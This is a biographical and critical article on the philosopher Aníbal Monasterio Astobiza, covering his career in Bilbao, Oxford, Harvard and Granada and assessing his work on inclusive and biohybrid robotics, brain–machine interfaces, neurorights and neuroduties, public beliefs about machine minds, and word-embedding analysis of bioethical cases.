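# Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza: career and work in AI ethics and neuroethics

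## Education and academic posts

Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza, who also publishes as Aníbal M. Astobiza, is a Basque philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence, robotics and neurotechnology. He trained first in philosophy and then in psychology and cognitive science, and now holds a research post in the Department of Philosophy I at the University of Granada. Much of his writing is in neuroethics, the study of ethical questions raised by neuroscience, including those about devices that read or alter brain activity. The university's profile of him describes his research as connecting the cognitive, biological and social sciences with applied ethics. The publications it highlights include *Tecnofilosofía*, a 2023 book on people's relations with machines, and journal articles on robots built partly from living tissue and on the use of language models in bioethics.

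### Degrees and doctoral thesis

Astobiza's first degree, in philosophy, is from the University of Deusto in Bilbao. His later qualifications are all from the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU). He lists them on his personal website as a master's in social psychology, a Diploma of Advanced Studies (a qualification that Spanish doctoral students used to take before the thesis) and a doctorate in cognitive science and humanities. Only the doctorate has a published date. The university announced in *Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza, Doctor in Cognitive Science and Humanities* (2014) that he defended his thesis on 12 June 2014 at its Institute for Logic, Cognition, Language and Information (ILCLI) in Donostia. The thesis, supervised by Jesús Ezquerro, has a Spanish title that translates as "Critical analysis of human social cognition from a historical perspective" and compares the main approaches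 to that subject.

Social cognition means the mental processes by which people understand other people's thoughts, feelings and intentions. For example, a woman in a café gets up to leave, pats her coat pockets, frowns and looks back at her table, and a stranger points to the phone lying under her newspaper. Almost everyone can do this without effort, but theorists disagree about how the stranger did it. He may have read her mind, attributing to her the belief that her phone was missing and the wish to find it, and then worked out what would help. Or he may have read only her behaviour. He has often seen people pat their pockets and then hunt for something, so he expected her to do the same. He would point to the phone in either case, so watching him can't show which explanation is right.

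The dispute is sharpest over animals, which cannot explain themselves afterwards. Monasterio Astobiza (2020) discusses this in some detail in *La comunicación bidireccional entre la cognición social y la cognición moral*. An ape that attributes mental states to others must still infer them from behaviour, so experimenters struggle to design a test that distinguishes it from an ape that only tracks behaviour.

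Some theorists also hold that nobody can have the concepts of belief and desire without words for them, which would make human social cognition unique. They point to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom Herbert Terrace's team at Columbia University tried to teach sign language. Nim learned some signs and used them to ask for things, but still behaved like a chimpanzee. Researchers who think the difference is one of degree cite evidence from great apes and from crows and their relatives. These birds remember what another bird has done and use it to predict what that bird will do next. The psychologist Howard Gardner instead treated skill with other people as one of seven separate intelligences. His critics answer that these are only variations in cognitive style within a single intelligence.

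In the article, Monasterio Astobiza proposes a model he calls "morality as social intelligence". He argues that morality and understanding other minds depend on each other. People need to know what others think to do them good and avoid harming them, and they need to know the norms in force to work out what others think. The stranger in the café can help only because he understands what the woman wants. If she had picked up somebody else's phone, he would need to know the rules about property to judge whether she had made a mistake or was stealing it. The article's weak point is that it treats "social cognition", "theory of mind" and "intelligence" as equivalent. This strains the comparison between theories, because the case for human uniqueness relies heavily on general problem-solving and Gardner's seven intelligences include musical ability.

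### Bilbao, Oxford and Harvard

Monasterio Astobiza wrote at least part of his thesis while working outside the university. On an older personal page, he lists a job as a cognitive stimulation monitor at Bizitegi, an organisation in Bilbao, from January 2013 to December 2016, and describes the work as teaching coping strategies. He had been there for about seventeen months when he received his doctorate.

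According to the same page, he held his first postdoctoral post from January 2017 to December 2019 at the University of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, with funding from the Basque Government. He seems to have kept his institutional base in the Basque Country throughout. The 2020 article, which he submitted in August 2019, gives his address as ILCLI, not Oxford, and the research portal of the University of the Basque Country lists him, under the name *Anibal Astobiza Monasterio*, as a researcher there from 2017 to 2023. One of the projects he credits in the article is titled "The Future of Social Cognition", so he was still working on the subject of his thesis while at Oxford. By then he was also working under INBOTS, a European robotics project. In 2019 he belonged to the Graduate Common Room, the graduate students' society, of Christ Church, Oxford.

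From October 2018, while still affiliated with Oxford, he was also a visiting fellow in global health and social medicine at the Center for Bioethics of Harvard Medical School. In the 2020 article he thanks the Basque Government for the Oxford grant and the Harvard centre for hosting him. This is his own account, but he gave it in a journal at the time, and it agrees with the older web page on both points. That page doesn't establish when the fellowship ended, because it still marks Harvard as "Present" and describes him as a postdoctoral researcher, although his university entries have long listed later posts. The page is fairly reliable for start dates but not for his current work.

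On his newer website, Astobiza lists a postdoctoral research stay at the Institute of Philosophy in Madrid, part of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), ahead of those at Oxford and Harvard. He gives no dates for it there, and there are none on his older page or in the university records. It is not known how long the stay lasted or whether it came with a salary. Txetxu Ausín, with whom he has written on robotics, works at the institute, which may explain the connection.

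### Granada and the EMERGIA contract

The Universidad de Granada's research portal lists him as a researcher there in 2021–2022, well before his present post, but doesn't give the type of post. Those years fall within the 2017–2023 period that UPV/EHU gives for him. He may have had two affiliations at once, or the portals may use different rules for dating affiliations. In May 2023, a congress programme on the legal-events site Eventos Jurídicos still listed him as a postdoctoral researcher at UPV/EHU.

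His collaboration with Granada researchers began before the 2021–2022 listing. The University of the Basque Country counts 16 publications that he wrote with them between 2019 and 2023, but the correct total is 15 because an article on health "nudges" appears twice. The publications cover care robots, misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic, the sharing of health data and rehabilitation professionals' views on brain–computer interfaces.

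He returned to Granada through EMERGIA, a programme through which the regional government of Andalusia pays for established researchers to join universities and research centres in the region. The region's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial de la Junta de Andalucía, published the terms of his round in *Extracto de la Resolución de 14 de diciembre de 2023* (2023). The government offered 42 four-year contracts, with extra money for a research project proposed by the candidate, and set aside up to 10.24 million euros, or roughly 244,000 euros per place. Candidates needed a doctorate between five and twelve years old and at least twelve months at universities or research centres outside the country where they had earned it. Monasterio Astobiza's doctorate was nine and a half years old when the call came out, and his three years at Oxford would have met the second condition. Candidates could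 be of any nationality, according to the Universidad de Granada's *Programa de Captación de talento investigador «EMERGIA»*, and successful ones then had to agree terms with a participating institution.

The regional ministry for universities, the Consejería de Universidad, Investigación e Innovación, published its provisional ranking, *Propuesta provisional de personas seleccionadas, entidades elegibles y trámite de audiencia*, signed on 18 July 2024. Humanities and artistic creation had four of the 42 places, and Monasterio Astobiza took the fourth with 94 points, half a point more than the first person on the reserve list.

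His contract began between the autumn of 2024 and late October 2025, but no public document gives the exact date. The final selection followed in the autumn of 2024, and in *Propuesta definitiva del Programa Emergia 2023* (2024) the university asked candidates who wanted to come to Granada to send their papers by 11 October, including a favourable report from the department they hoped to join. The Universidad de Granada (2025) created his profile page on 22 October 2025 and last edited it a week later, by which time it described him as an EMERGIA professor and researcher. A full four-year term would end between late 2028 and late 2029. His whereabouts between the end of the UPV/EHU listing in 2023 and the start of this contract are undocumented.

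### Research groups

The department's 2026 directory, the Universidad de Granada's *Grupos y líneas de investigación*, shows that his interests have broadened since his thesis. They still include the philosophy of cognitive science and the history of psychology and neuroscience, but now also cover the ethics of AI and data, experimental philosophy, and moral psychology. The last two fields use surveys and experiments to study how people actually make moral and philosophical judgements.

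He belongs to three groups. The one closest to his work on machines is GETTEC, the Research Group in Technological Ethics, which the university's entries for him spell "GETEC". Its other members in the department include Francisco Lara and Joan Llorca, who study the ethics of AI, and Pablo Neira Castro, who works on technologies for enhancing human abilities.

ESPACyOS's full name translates roughly as "Public Health Ethics for Action, Care and Social Observation", and its members work on subjects far from robotics. María Belmonte studies medical assistance at the end of life and organ donation, while Ester Massó Guijarro studies childbirth, breastfeeding and obstetric violence. LIBERESP, the Ibero-American Laboratory of Ethics and Public Health, works on related subjects, and four of the five colleagues in the Granada department who list it also list ESPACyOS.

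Monasterio Astobiza is one of only two people in the directory who belong to all three. The other, Gonzalo Díaz Cobacho, works on AI ethics and the determination of death. These memberships suit Monasterio Astobiza's current project, CONFIIA, a study of trust in medical AI of which he is co-principal investigator.

### The two forms of his name

Monasterio Astobiza has two surnames, as most Spaniards do, but sources don't always give both in full. UPV/EHU announced his doctorate in 2014 under the name "Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza", which he also used on the 2020 article. His current Granada profile shortens the first surname to an initial, "Aníbal M. Astobiza", and the department's directory omits it.

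Official lists reverse his surnames. The list of admitted EMERGIA candidates published by the Consejería de Universidad, Investigación e Innovación in June 2024 (*Resolución de la Dirección General de Planificación de la Investigación*) gives Astobiza as his first surname and Monasterio as his second. The UPV/EHU portal uses the same order. Spanish law lets people swap their surnames, and he may have done so, but nothing he or his universities have published explains the change. Anyone looking for his work has to search under both Monasterio and Astobiza.

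## Work on robots and neurotechnology with Txetxu Ausín and others

Txetxu Ausín works on public ethics, bioethics, human rights and the philosophy of new technologies at the CSIC Institute of Philosophy in Madrid. Like Monasterio Astobiza, he earned his doctorate at UPV/EHU. He founded *Dilemata*, an online journal of applied ethics, where Monasterio Astobiza published an article on the ethics of algorithms in 2017. According to CSIC (2023), Ausín became president of its ethics committee in 2022.

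Monasterio Astobiza and Ausín have written together mainly about machines that work close to the human body or connect to it. They published two articles in 2019, one on inclusive robotics and the other on brain–machine interfaces, and a text on neurorights with Ricardo Morte in 2020. Their survey of Spanish rehabilitation professionals appeared in *AI and Society* in 2023. They still work together, and Ausín's biography on the Globernance institute's website lists him as part of CONFIIA, the medical AI project that Monasterio Astobiza co-leads.

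### INBOTS and inclusive robotics

The first of the 2019 articles came out of INBOTS ("Inclusive Robotics for a better Society"), a European network that ran from January 2018 to June 2021. The EU funded it to bring people together rather than to build robots. It focused on interactive robots, which the University of Leeds' *Inclusive Robotics for a better Society (INBOTS)* defines as any that interact with people at close quarters. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the network aimed to create a hub where experts could debate and work out a model of responsible research for robotics. It divided its participants into four "pillars": engineers; businesses; specialists in ethics, law and economics; and a group combining users, policymakers and the general public.

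The project's partners included PAL Robotics, which makes robots that work alongside people; the research centre TECNALIA, which worked on technical standards; and the University of Leeds. The Institute of Philosophy received €82,717.95. CSIC's *Inclusive Robotics for a better Society (INBOTS)* names only Ausín and his colleague Mario Toboso as members of its team. Monasterio Astobiza contributed as an outside collaborator of the institute, funded by his Basque Government grant.

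People in the network used "inclusive" in more than one sense. In a keynote at an INBOTS workshop, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh linked it to responsibility. Coeckelbergh (2020) argued that a self-driving car cannot be responsible for an accident it causes, and that it is hard to say which human is, because so many people and devices contribute to the car's behaviour. On this view, robotics is inclusive when somebody can answer for its consequences to everyone it affects.

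Monasterio Astobiza's group stressed participation. *Bringing inclusivity to robotics with INBOTS* (Monasterio, Toboso and colleagues, 2019) presented the network in a single page of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The other authors were Manuel Aparicio, Ausín, Daniel López, Morte and José Luis Pons, who edited the proceedings of the network's 2018 conference. In *¿Por qué ética para la Inteligencia Artificial?*, Ausín (2021) later cited the group's 2019 work for the principle that researchers should use inclusive and participatory methods at every stage. For a walking exoskeleton, that would mean asking people with spinal injuries what they want it to do before anyone designs it, because engineers have already made most of the important decisions by the time there is a prototype to test.

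INBOTS produced white papers on markets, ethics, standards, regulation and public acceptance, and a report on robotics education. The paper on standards included strategies for factory exoskeletons and remotely operated surgical robots. The consortium concluded that it had met its objectives, which were mostly documents and meetings. However, the public summary gives no example of a robot whose design changed as a result. It lists a "measurable evolution" in public understanding of robots among the expected effects, but includes no measurement of it.

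### Care robots

Monasterio Astobiza did his work on care robots with colleagues from his Granada circle. *Exploring the Ethics of Interaction with Care Robots* (2023) is a chapter in a Springer series on ethics, law and technology. He is the third of its four authors, after Martínez-López and Díaz-Cobacho and before Rodríguez López.

Ausín has written about care robots separately, for BIODAT, a project on the ethics and law of health data. The Murcia region's science agency funded BIODAT, and Ausín lists it among his projects in his 2021 paper, but there is no sign that Monasterio Astobiza took part. He did not write or co-write any of the nine chapters in the project's book, *Tecnología para la salud* (2023).

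In that book, Ausín, Belén Liedo and Daniel López argue that it is a mistake to think of a care robot as a substitute for a carer. Care usually involves a network of people, some of whom depend on others who have more power. A robot introduced into such a network can deceive or manipulate the person it looks after, or leave them with less human contact. The three want designers to earn people's trust by building social values into the devices and involving users. Their case is strongest against replacing a carer outright. It is less clear what follows for a machine that only lifts patients out of bed, since a nurse might use the time saved to talk to them, or a manager might use it to cut the nurse's hours.

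### Robots with living parts

A biohybrid robot is part living and part engineered. Muscle cells grown on a soft skeleton can move the robot by contracting, neurons can control it, and an insect's antenna can detect chemicals. Laboratories have built small biohybrid robots that crawl, swim and grip.

*Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2024, sets out the field's ethical issues. Rafael Mestre, of the University of Southampton, and Monasterio Astobiza contributed equally. Their co-authors were the engineers Victoria Webster-Wood and Taher Saif and the political scientist Matt Ryan. The paper gives Monasterio Astobiza's address as UPV/EHU's Department of Public Law, but the team submitted it in August 2023, so the address doesn't show where he was working when it was published.

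Engineers want to use living tissue because it can heal itself and adapt to its surroundings, but it makes robots less precise. No known laws predict how living cells interact, so two robots made by the same process may behave differently. This matters for safety because a successful test of one robot is weaker evidence about the next than it would be with an ordinary machine.

The authors found little discussion of ethics in their field. In May 2023 they searched a database of scientific literature and found 1,648 publications on biohybrid devices. Of these, 11 had a word beginning with "ethic" in the title, abstract or keywords, and only five of those were relevant. The authors acknowledge that the search would miss papers that discuss ethics only in the main text.

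They sort the problems into three themes and invent a scenario for each. "Interactivity" covers the robots' effects on people and the environment. "Integrability" covers robots that become part of a human body. In its scenario, only the very rich can afford an artificial arm with muscle from live animals, and some buy one to become stronger than normal. The last theme is moral status. In its scenario, household robots gain more kinds of tissue every year, until their owners begin to wonder whether the robots feel pain.

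In the scenario for interactivity, a swimming robot propelled by invertebrate muscle cleans the sea. One compartment takes in nutrients to keep the muscle alive, and another breaks down microplastics. The scientists release the robot only in badly polluted areas, and it degrades after some time. But it still enters the food chain, and experts warn that some species that eat it could die out and that microplastics could end up in human food.

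A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would compare the damage from the swimmers with the damage from leaving the plastic where it is. A deontologist, who judges actions by moral rules, may hold that it is wrong to harm the environment even if the sea ends up cleaner overall. According to the paper, some people find no amount of damage acceptable. This very strict version of the deontological view would presumably also forbid collecting the plastic with diesel boats.

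The paper also applies the philosopher Hans Jonas's ethics of responsibility, which involves checking whether a technology meets a need that existed before it. The swimmer meets such a need, because the pollution was already there. An artificial arm for someone who has lost one also does, but an arm that makes a healthy buyer stronger does not. Virtue ethics, the fourth theory in the paper, is concerned with what a prudent and compassionate person would do. It is most useful for the household robots, because people who are careful not to hurt a machine that might be sentient also practise kindness.

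These theories don't settle whether to release the swimmer, and the authors don't try to. They use the disagreements to find questions that researchers should ask, and from these they derive six requirements for governing the field:

- assess risks and benefits separately for each use
- consider harm to fairness, equality and the environment
- hold scientists to a common good that includes ecosystems
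- discuss the robots' moral status across disciplines
- involve the people affected
- teach the public enough about the technology to make informed decisions.

For the swimmer, the first would mean finding out what eats it before anyone releases it, and the fifth might mean consulting fishing communities.

Another of their scenarios shows why the scale of use matters. A company makes drones with bird muscle, and every ten drones harm one wild bird, so 1,000 drones would harm 100 birds. If the company reduced the harm to one bird per 50 drones but sold 100,000 drones, they would harm 2,000 birds, yet a regulator who looked only at the harm per drone would record an improvement.

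Monasterio Astobiza and his co-authors make modest practical recommendations. Laboratories should train their staff in responsible research and include ethics statements in their papers, as many AI conferences already require. Universities should adapt their review boards to this kind of work without creating excessive paperwork, and countries should agree on an international framework. The co-authors present these measures as an opportunity, not a set of instructions. They also appeal to researchers' self-interest, warning that if scientists don't take the lead, a moral panic could result in much blunter rules.

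Some people may well react with disgust, as the authors expected. A blogger at the University of Nottingham (2024) described coming across the bird-muscle drones in the paper "to my horror". One blog post does not show what the public thinks, which is unexplored according to the paper.

The weakness of voluntary steps is that a laboratory bears the burden of taking them whether or not its rivals do the same. In *Future Ethics* (2026), Monasterio Astobiza, Astakhov and Mestre use game theory to argue that ethical failure in the field is mostly a failure of coordination. Researchers may privately accept a principle and still not act on it, because they can't be sure that others will. Their remedy is to make expectations public, through open commitments and bodies that monitor the field. This works best where people already agree in private. The 2024 paper had concluded that people rarely agree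 about the dilemmas of new technologies, and on a question such as the swimmer's release, a public commitment might only make the disagreement more visible. He and his co-authors partly allow for this by calling for "pluralistic coordination" rather than a single ethical code.

Mestre has since tried another approach without him. *Biohybrid robotics and the case for boundary ethics* (Mestre and Astakhov, 2026) proposes a flexible framework in which disciplines negotiate their responsibilities and biohybrids receive varying degrees of moral consideration.

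### Acting through a brain–machine interface

The second 2019 article with Ausín, *Traducir el pensamiento en acción*, concerns machines that carry out a person's intentions. Monasterio Astobiza, Ausín and colleagues (2019) describe their work as part of INBOTS and EXTEND, another European project on two-way connections between machines and the nervous system. Monasterio Astobiza therefore contributed to research under EXTEND, although that doesn't make him a formal member of its team.

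In a brain–machine interface of this kind, sensors record electrical activity in the brain, an algorithm called a decoder turns it into a command, and a device such as a robotic arm carries out the command. For example, when a paralysed woman intends to pick up a cup, the decoder detects the intention and the arm lifts the cup.

On the classical philosophical theory of action, which the authors take from Donald Davidson and John Searle, something is an action if an intention caused it. Waiting in a supermarket queue is an action, while being pushed by the person behind is just an event. Davidson also held that every action is ultimately a movement of the body. The woman has not moved, yet she seems to have done something. The authors call this a "surrogate action", which has the same physical result as an ordinary action but involves no bodily movement.

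The theory had trouble with control even before such devices existed. In the article's example, Pedro intends to kill Juan, and the thought makes him so nervous that his finger twitches on the trigger and the gun goes off. His intention caused the death, but he didn't control the movement. With an interface, part of the route from intention to result runs through software that the user cannot inspect. Modern decoders learn from data and may correct or complete a signal much as a phone completes a word. If the woman usually wants the cup, the arm may fetch it when she wanted the spoon beside it. Somebody could also tamper with the decoder remotely, which the article calls "brainjacking". The article uses the phrase "the ethical problem of agency" for the problem of how to establish that the machine's prediction matches what the user intended.

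They also argue that two people who imagine a tennis backhand probably represent it differently in their brains, so an algorithm can't assume that the same intention always produces the same brain activity. Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating a decoder to each user's own signals. Automatic correction is the harder problem, since it can override a signal that the decoder has read correctly.

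The law has a similar difficulty, because many legal systems define acts as voluntary bodily movements, so it is unclear who would be responsible if the arm hurt someone. Some writers conclude that a surrogate action isn't an act in the strict legal sense, while others would treat the device as part of the user's body. The article endorses neither view. It calls for systems that people can understand, predict and control, and for new human rights to protect the mind.

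### From neurorights to neuroduties

Those rights are neurorights, which Ienca (2021), in *On Neurorights*, defines as principles of freedom or entitlement that concern a person's brain and mind. The 2019 article takes its list from Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, who had proposed four in 2017:

- cognitive liberty, the freedom to decide for oneself about using neurotechnology
- mental privacy, protection against unauthorised access to brain data
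- mental integrity, protection against manipulation of mental activity
- psychological continuity, protection against other people altering one's identity.

The last of these can matter even when the technology works well. *Consent in flux* discusses patients who lose a brain implant against their will after it has become part of how they think and act. Cassinadri and Ienca hold that removing such an implant takes away part of the person. The legal scholar Bublitz questions whether such cases call for new rights, arguing that existing ones can deal with many of the same concerns.

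A neuroduty would bind the person whose brain it is. Monasterio Astobiza and the legal scholar Íñigo de Miguel Beriain introduced the idea in "From neurorights to neuroduties: the case of personal identity", which *Bioethics Open Research* published in 2024. Payán Ellacuria, in *IDENTITY*, cites them when asking whether people should have a duty to preserve their own psychological continuity. Payán Ellacuria imagines people who add false memories to feel better, or erase parts of their lives that include crimes. The case for a duty that these examples suggest has four steps:

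1. Neurotechnology may one day let people change the memories that connect their present selves to their past.
2. The right to psychological continuity protects them from changes that others impose, and does not stop them from making such changes themselves.
3. Some voluntary changes affect other people. Someone who erases the memory of a crime, for instance, might ask a court for a lighter punishment or none.
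4. If the law should prevent this, it needs a limit on what people may do to their own minds, and a right that they can waive won't provide one.

The second step is the strongest because it follows from how Ienca and Andorno define the right. Inglese and Lavazza (2021) had already considered people who do not want protection from neurotechnology, and a right does little to protect them from their own choices. The third step is weaker because courts already convict people who cannot remember what they did, so a criminal who erased a memory would not automatically escape punishment. A narrower rule against destroying evidence might be enough, and it would not affect someone who only wants to forget a bereavement.

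More generally, nobody has said how much change counts as a break in identity. *A Critical Perspective on NeuroRights* raises this problem as an objection to the right to personal identity. Any intervention in the brain might alter the mind in some way, so a ban on technology that disrupts the self could amount to a ban on all neurotechnology. The objection is stronger against a duty to stay the same person. A patient whose treatment for depression might change her personality can waive a right and go ahead, but a duty could forbid the treatment. Defenders of the duty would have to say which changes it allows, and neither Monasterio Astobiza nor de Miguel Beriain appears to have replied to the objection in print.

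## Studies of machine minds and of language models in bioethics

Monasterio Astobiza has written in a book for general readers about whether machines could have minds, and has surveyed people on whether they think machines already have them. In 2025 he studied whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, can help ethicists find vague wording in medical cases.

### *Tecnofilosofía*

The book's central idea is the *mundo-máquina*, or "machine-world". Astobiza applies the word "machine" to the internet, human beings, nature and even the universe, as well as to cars and lifts, according to the publisher's summary (Plaza y Valdés, *Tecnofilosofía*, 2023). The seven chapters cover conscious machines, the merging of people with machines, and the social and political effects of living with them.

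Such a wide definition makes conscious machines seem less strange. If a human being is a machine, then at least one kind of machine is already conscious, and the remaining question is whether engineers can build another. The definition doesn't settle that question, because it also includes thunderstorms, which nobody expects to become conscious.

Astobiza's *Tecnofilosofía* (2023) opens with a letter to a child about to be born into the "age of machines", which he dates from the Industrial Revolution. He tells the child that people now live longer, eat better and suffer less violence, and that one person's survival no longer comes at another's expense. Much of this wellbeing would collapse without machines, a dependence he calls the "technological imperative". He concludes that anyone who blocks change, innovation and growth opposes human wellbeing, because people have a moral duty to keep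 improving it and machines make that possible.

He also writes that economic growth no longer requires people to plunder finite natural resources, because machines produce more with less. That doesn't follow, because a factory can halve the metal in each phone and still use more metal if it sells three times as many phones. The bird-muscle drones in his 2024 paper on biohybrid robots illustrate the same problem.

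In a review of Mark Coeckelbergh's *La ética de los robots*, Yoldi López (2024) notes that *Tecnofilosofía* explores a "relational behaviourism" about how people should treat robots in a future with more of them. She likens it to the philosopher John Danaher's ethical behaviourism, which she describes as the view that an agent can have ethical responsibilities without being conscious. On this view, people would judge a care robot by how it behaves towards the patient, whatever goes on inside it. A manufacturer could then blame the robot for an injury, a danger Coeckelbergh avoids by insisting that, for now, humans must answer for what robots do. Yoldi López's remark, made in a footnote, shows that Monasterio Astobiza explores the position but not that he holds it.

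### Views on advanced AI and regulation

His fullest statement on regulation is older than the book. In *Gobernanza global de la IA*, Monasterio Astobiza (2021) rejects a moratorium on regulating AI, as distinct from one on building it. Supporters of such a moratorium say that regulation kills innovation. He replies that AI already affects millions of people, since algorithms help to decide who gets a job, a loan or parole. This is a good reason to have rules, but it doesn't show that they would do little harm to innovation.

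He tries to win over sceptics by distinguishing "soft" governance, such as technical standards for engineers to follow early in development, from "hard" governance, legal bans on uses whose risks outweigh their benefits. Hard governance would block some innovation for the sake of human wellbeing. The book's opening letter does not allow for this trade-off, so its conclusion needs a qualification that he had made two years earlier.

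In the same article he suggests treating AI as an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, as people treat climate change. Emissions from one country warm all the others, and he thinks the risks of AI cross borders in a similar way, so countries have to coordinate. The comparison doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

He sees the race between the United States and China to master AI as an obstacle. The first to succeed would gain a self-reinforcing advantage, so both have a motive to put safety second. He calls the race senseless from the standpoint of the common good, because nobody loses when countries share algorithms and talent. But earlier in the article he lists autonomous weapons, synthetic videos that spread false news, and facial recognition used to persecute particular groups. Sharing those capabilities could do great harm. His argument is much stronger for medical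 software or AI safety methods.

Most of the article is about more immediate problems: automated political propaganda, biased algorithms and unemployment. He was fairly calm about unemployment, writing that a world without work was still very far off. He held these views in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. No developed argument of his about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, has been found. His survey paper mentions a future in which machines surpass and enslave people, calls it a "dystopian narrative", and then turns to public opinion of existing machines.

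### A survey on minds and free will

Astobiza surveyed 25 people in Spain for *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* (2023). The journal *AI and Ethics* received the paper in March 2023, accepted it in June and included it in its 2024 volume. He doesn't say when he ran the survey, but he accessed some of the paper's web references in October 2019 and submitted it only a little over three months after ChatGPT's release, so the respondents may well have never used a modern chatbot.

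His doctoral thesis was on how people understand one another's minds, and in this study he asked whether they extend that understanding to machines. Participants answered anonymously online, first rating from 1 to 7 how important emotion, memory, perception, reason and language are for something to count as a mind.

Next they read about public presentations that either advanced robots or a team of presenters might give. They saw a photograph of a humanoid robot called Sophia and another of a group of people called "Speakers Inc.", and answered six yes-or-no questions about each. Three questions were about feelings (fear, stress and satisfaction), and the other three were about whether Sophia or the presenters could communicate, think and plan.

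To ask about free will, he described a man called John sitting in his self-driving car. In one version, John isn't touching the steering wheel, and participants said whether the car "acted freely". In the other, John is touching the wheel, and participants said whether he acted freely. Every participant answered both versions.

Participants attributed mind and free will more consistently to the humans than to the machines, with a p-value below 0.002. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there were really none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The paper's other figures are much weaker:

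- Astobiza writes that cognition and experience both determine whether people perceive a mind, but the p-values are 0.104 and 0.164, so neither result is statistically significant.
- He reports that the two depend on each other with p < 1.00, which would be true of almost any data.
- For the importance ratings he found no significant difference between the five attributes. The p-value appears as 484,614, which is impossible for a probability and is presumably a misplaced decimal point.

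He concludes that people think artificial systems have neither minds nor free will. The survey doesn't establish this, because he doesn't report how many people answered yes or no. If 24 of the 25 had said the presenters could plan and 12 had said the same of Sophia, the difference would be statistically significant even though almost half the sample had said a robot could plan.

The cases being compared also differ in more than one way. Sophia is an individual, while Speakers Inc. is a team with a company's name, and people might hesitate to say that a company feels fear. In the driving question, "freely" could mean that the car chose its route or only that nothing blocked it. Astobiza's paper defines free will as control over oneself, other objects or a situation, but the question as he reports it doesn't include this definition.

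He acknowledges that the sample was small and made up of people he could easily reach. Elsewhere in the paper, he calls them randomly selected and gives a margin of error of 20%. That figure is about right for a random sample of 25, but it means little for people who responded to an advertisement. He recommends repeating the study with larger and more varied groups.

Even a perfect survey of people's beliefs about machines would not settle what machines are. Astobiza thinks that robots have no genuine mental states, but that people can still treat them as if they did by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. For example, a chess player may say that the computer "wants" her queen because this predicts its next move better than anything she knows about its circuits.

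People readily attribute minds to objects. Astobiza cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants an animation of two triangles and a circle. All but one described it as a story, with shapes that chased or helped each other. Someone who answers on a questionnaire that the robot Sophia has no mind might still apologise after bumping into it. Astobiza recommends giving robots human-like cues, such as gaze and gesture, so that people trust them.

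A newer study, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), builds on 2007 work in which Gray and colleagues asked people about 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. They found that people judge minds on two scales: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to sense and feel. The 2025 study compared AIs with other entities and found that perceived experience was relatively important in the moral attributions people made to AIs. Astobiza's questions divide in much the same way, with fear, stress and satisfaction belonging to experience. Readers would have learned more about how his participants thought people should treat Sophia from separate counts for those three than from a single verdict on whether she has a mind.

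### Measuring vague language in bioethics

*The Geometry of Language* (Astobiza, 2025) starts from the worry that patients and doctors misunderstand each other when a word has several meanings. In linguistics, colexification is the use of one word for several concepts, such as Spanish *dedo* for both fingers and toes. Astobiza wrote short bioethical cases in two versions, one with vague wording ("high colexification") and one with precise wording ("low colexification"), and compared the versions using word embeddings.

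A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Astobiza used Word2Vec, a small neural network that learns the numbers by predicting which words appear near each other. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that point in similar directions. To compare two vectors A and B, he calculated their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

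The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Real vectors may have a hundred numbers, but in this invented example they have two: "surgery" is (4, 3), "hip" is (3, 4) and "options" is (−3, 4), so each has length 5. The similarity between "surgery" and "hip" is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25, or 0.96. Astobiza then subtracted the similarity from 1 to get a distance.

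| Pair | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| surgery, hip | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| hip, options | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| surgery, options | 0 | 1 |

In one of his cases, a woman called Ana has to decide whether to consent to an operation. He took eight words from the vague version, including "treatment", "condition", "options" and "plan", and nine from the precise version, including "surgery", "hip", "osteoarthritis", "infection" and "clots". He put the distance between every pair of words in a table and used a clustering program to draw a tree that joins the closest words first. He had posted his *Hierarchical dendrogram code* (2024) online the previous October.

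He found that the words from the precise versions were generally closer together and formed tighter clusters. He calls this the "Lexical Clarity and Semantic Adjacency Principle", the idea that precise language reduces the distance between key terms and makes an ethical case more coherent.

The problem is that the two versions have different word lists. "Hip", "surgery" and "osteoarthritis" are close because they belong to the same topic, and they would be close in any text about hips, however badly written. "Options" and "plan" also appear in texts about pensions and holidays. The distances therefore probably measure how specialised the vocabulary is.

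Specialised vocabulary can be precise and still baffle a patient. Word2Vec would probably place "arthroplasty" and "thromboembolism" closer together than "operation" and "problem", but Ana may understand only the second pair. A standard Word2Vec model also gives each word a single vector, whatever the sentence, so "surgery carries a risk of infection" and "surgery carries no risk of infection" contain the same key terms at the same distances. A patient who read the wrong one could make a terrible decision.

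The measurements also have problems. Astobiza says in one place that the model was already trained and in another that it was trained on his own cases. A handful of short cases is far too little text to learn reliable vectors from. Some of the distances depend partly on his own judgement of how close two concepts are, so the measure is not independent of his expectations. In several passages he swaps the labels and describes the high-colexification versions as the clearer ones. He also reports that "treatment", "risks" and "consent" clustered closely in the vague version of Ana's case and more loosely in the precise one, which is the opposite of his principle.

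He also did not test any readers. He writes that clearer language "presumably" leads to better comprehension, and FiloLab's *Publicación* (2025), a summary by a philosophy group at Granada, similarly infers better ethical deliberation from coherent wording. A simple, direct test would be to give each version to a different group of patients and ask them what Ana is agreeing to and what could go wrong.

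Word2Vec is also much simpler than the large language models named in the paper's title. Astobiza used models from OpenAI and Google to repeat the analysis and draw the figures, and says that the results were identical. His wider claims about such models rest mostly on philosophical argument. He sees a model as a tool for ethicists, not a moral agent, because it can write "I promise" without intending to do anything. A committee could use it to produce arguments on both sides of a case about an experimental therapy, for example, and find an objection it had missed.

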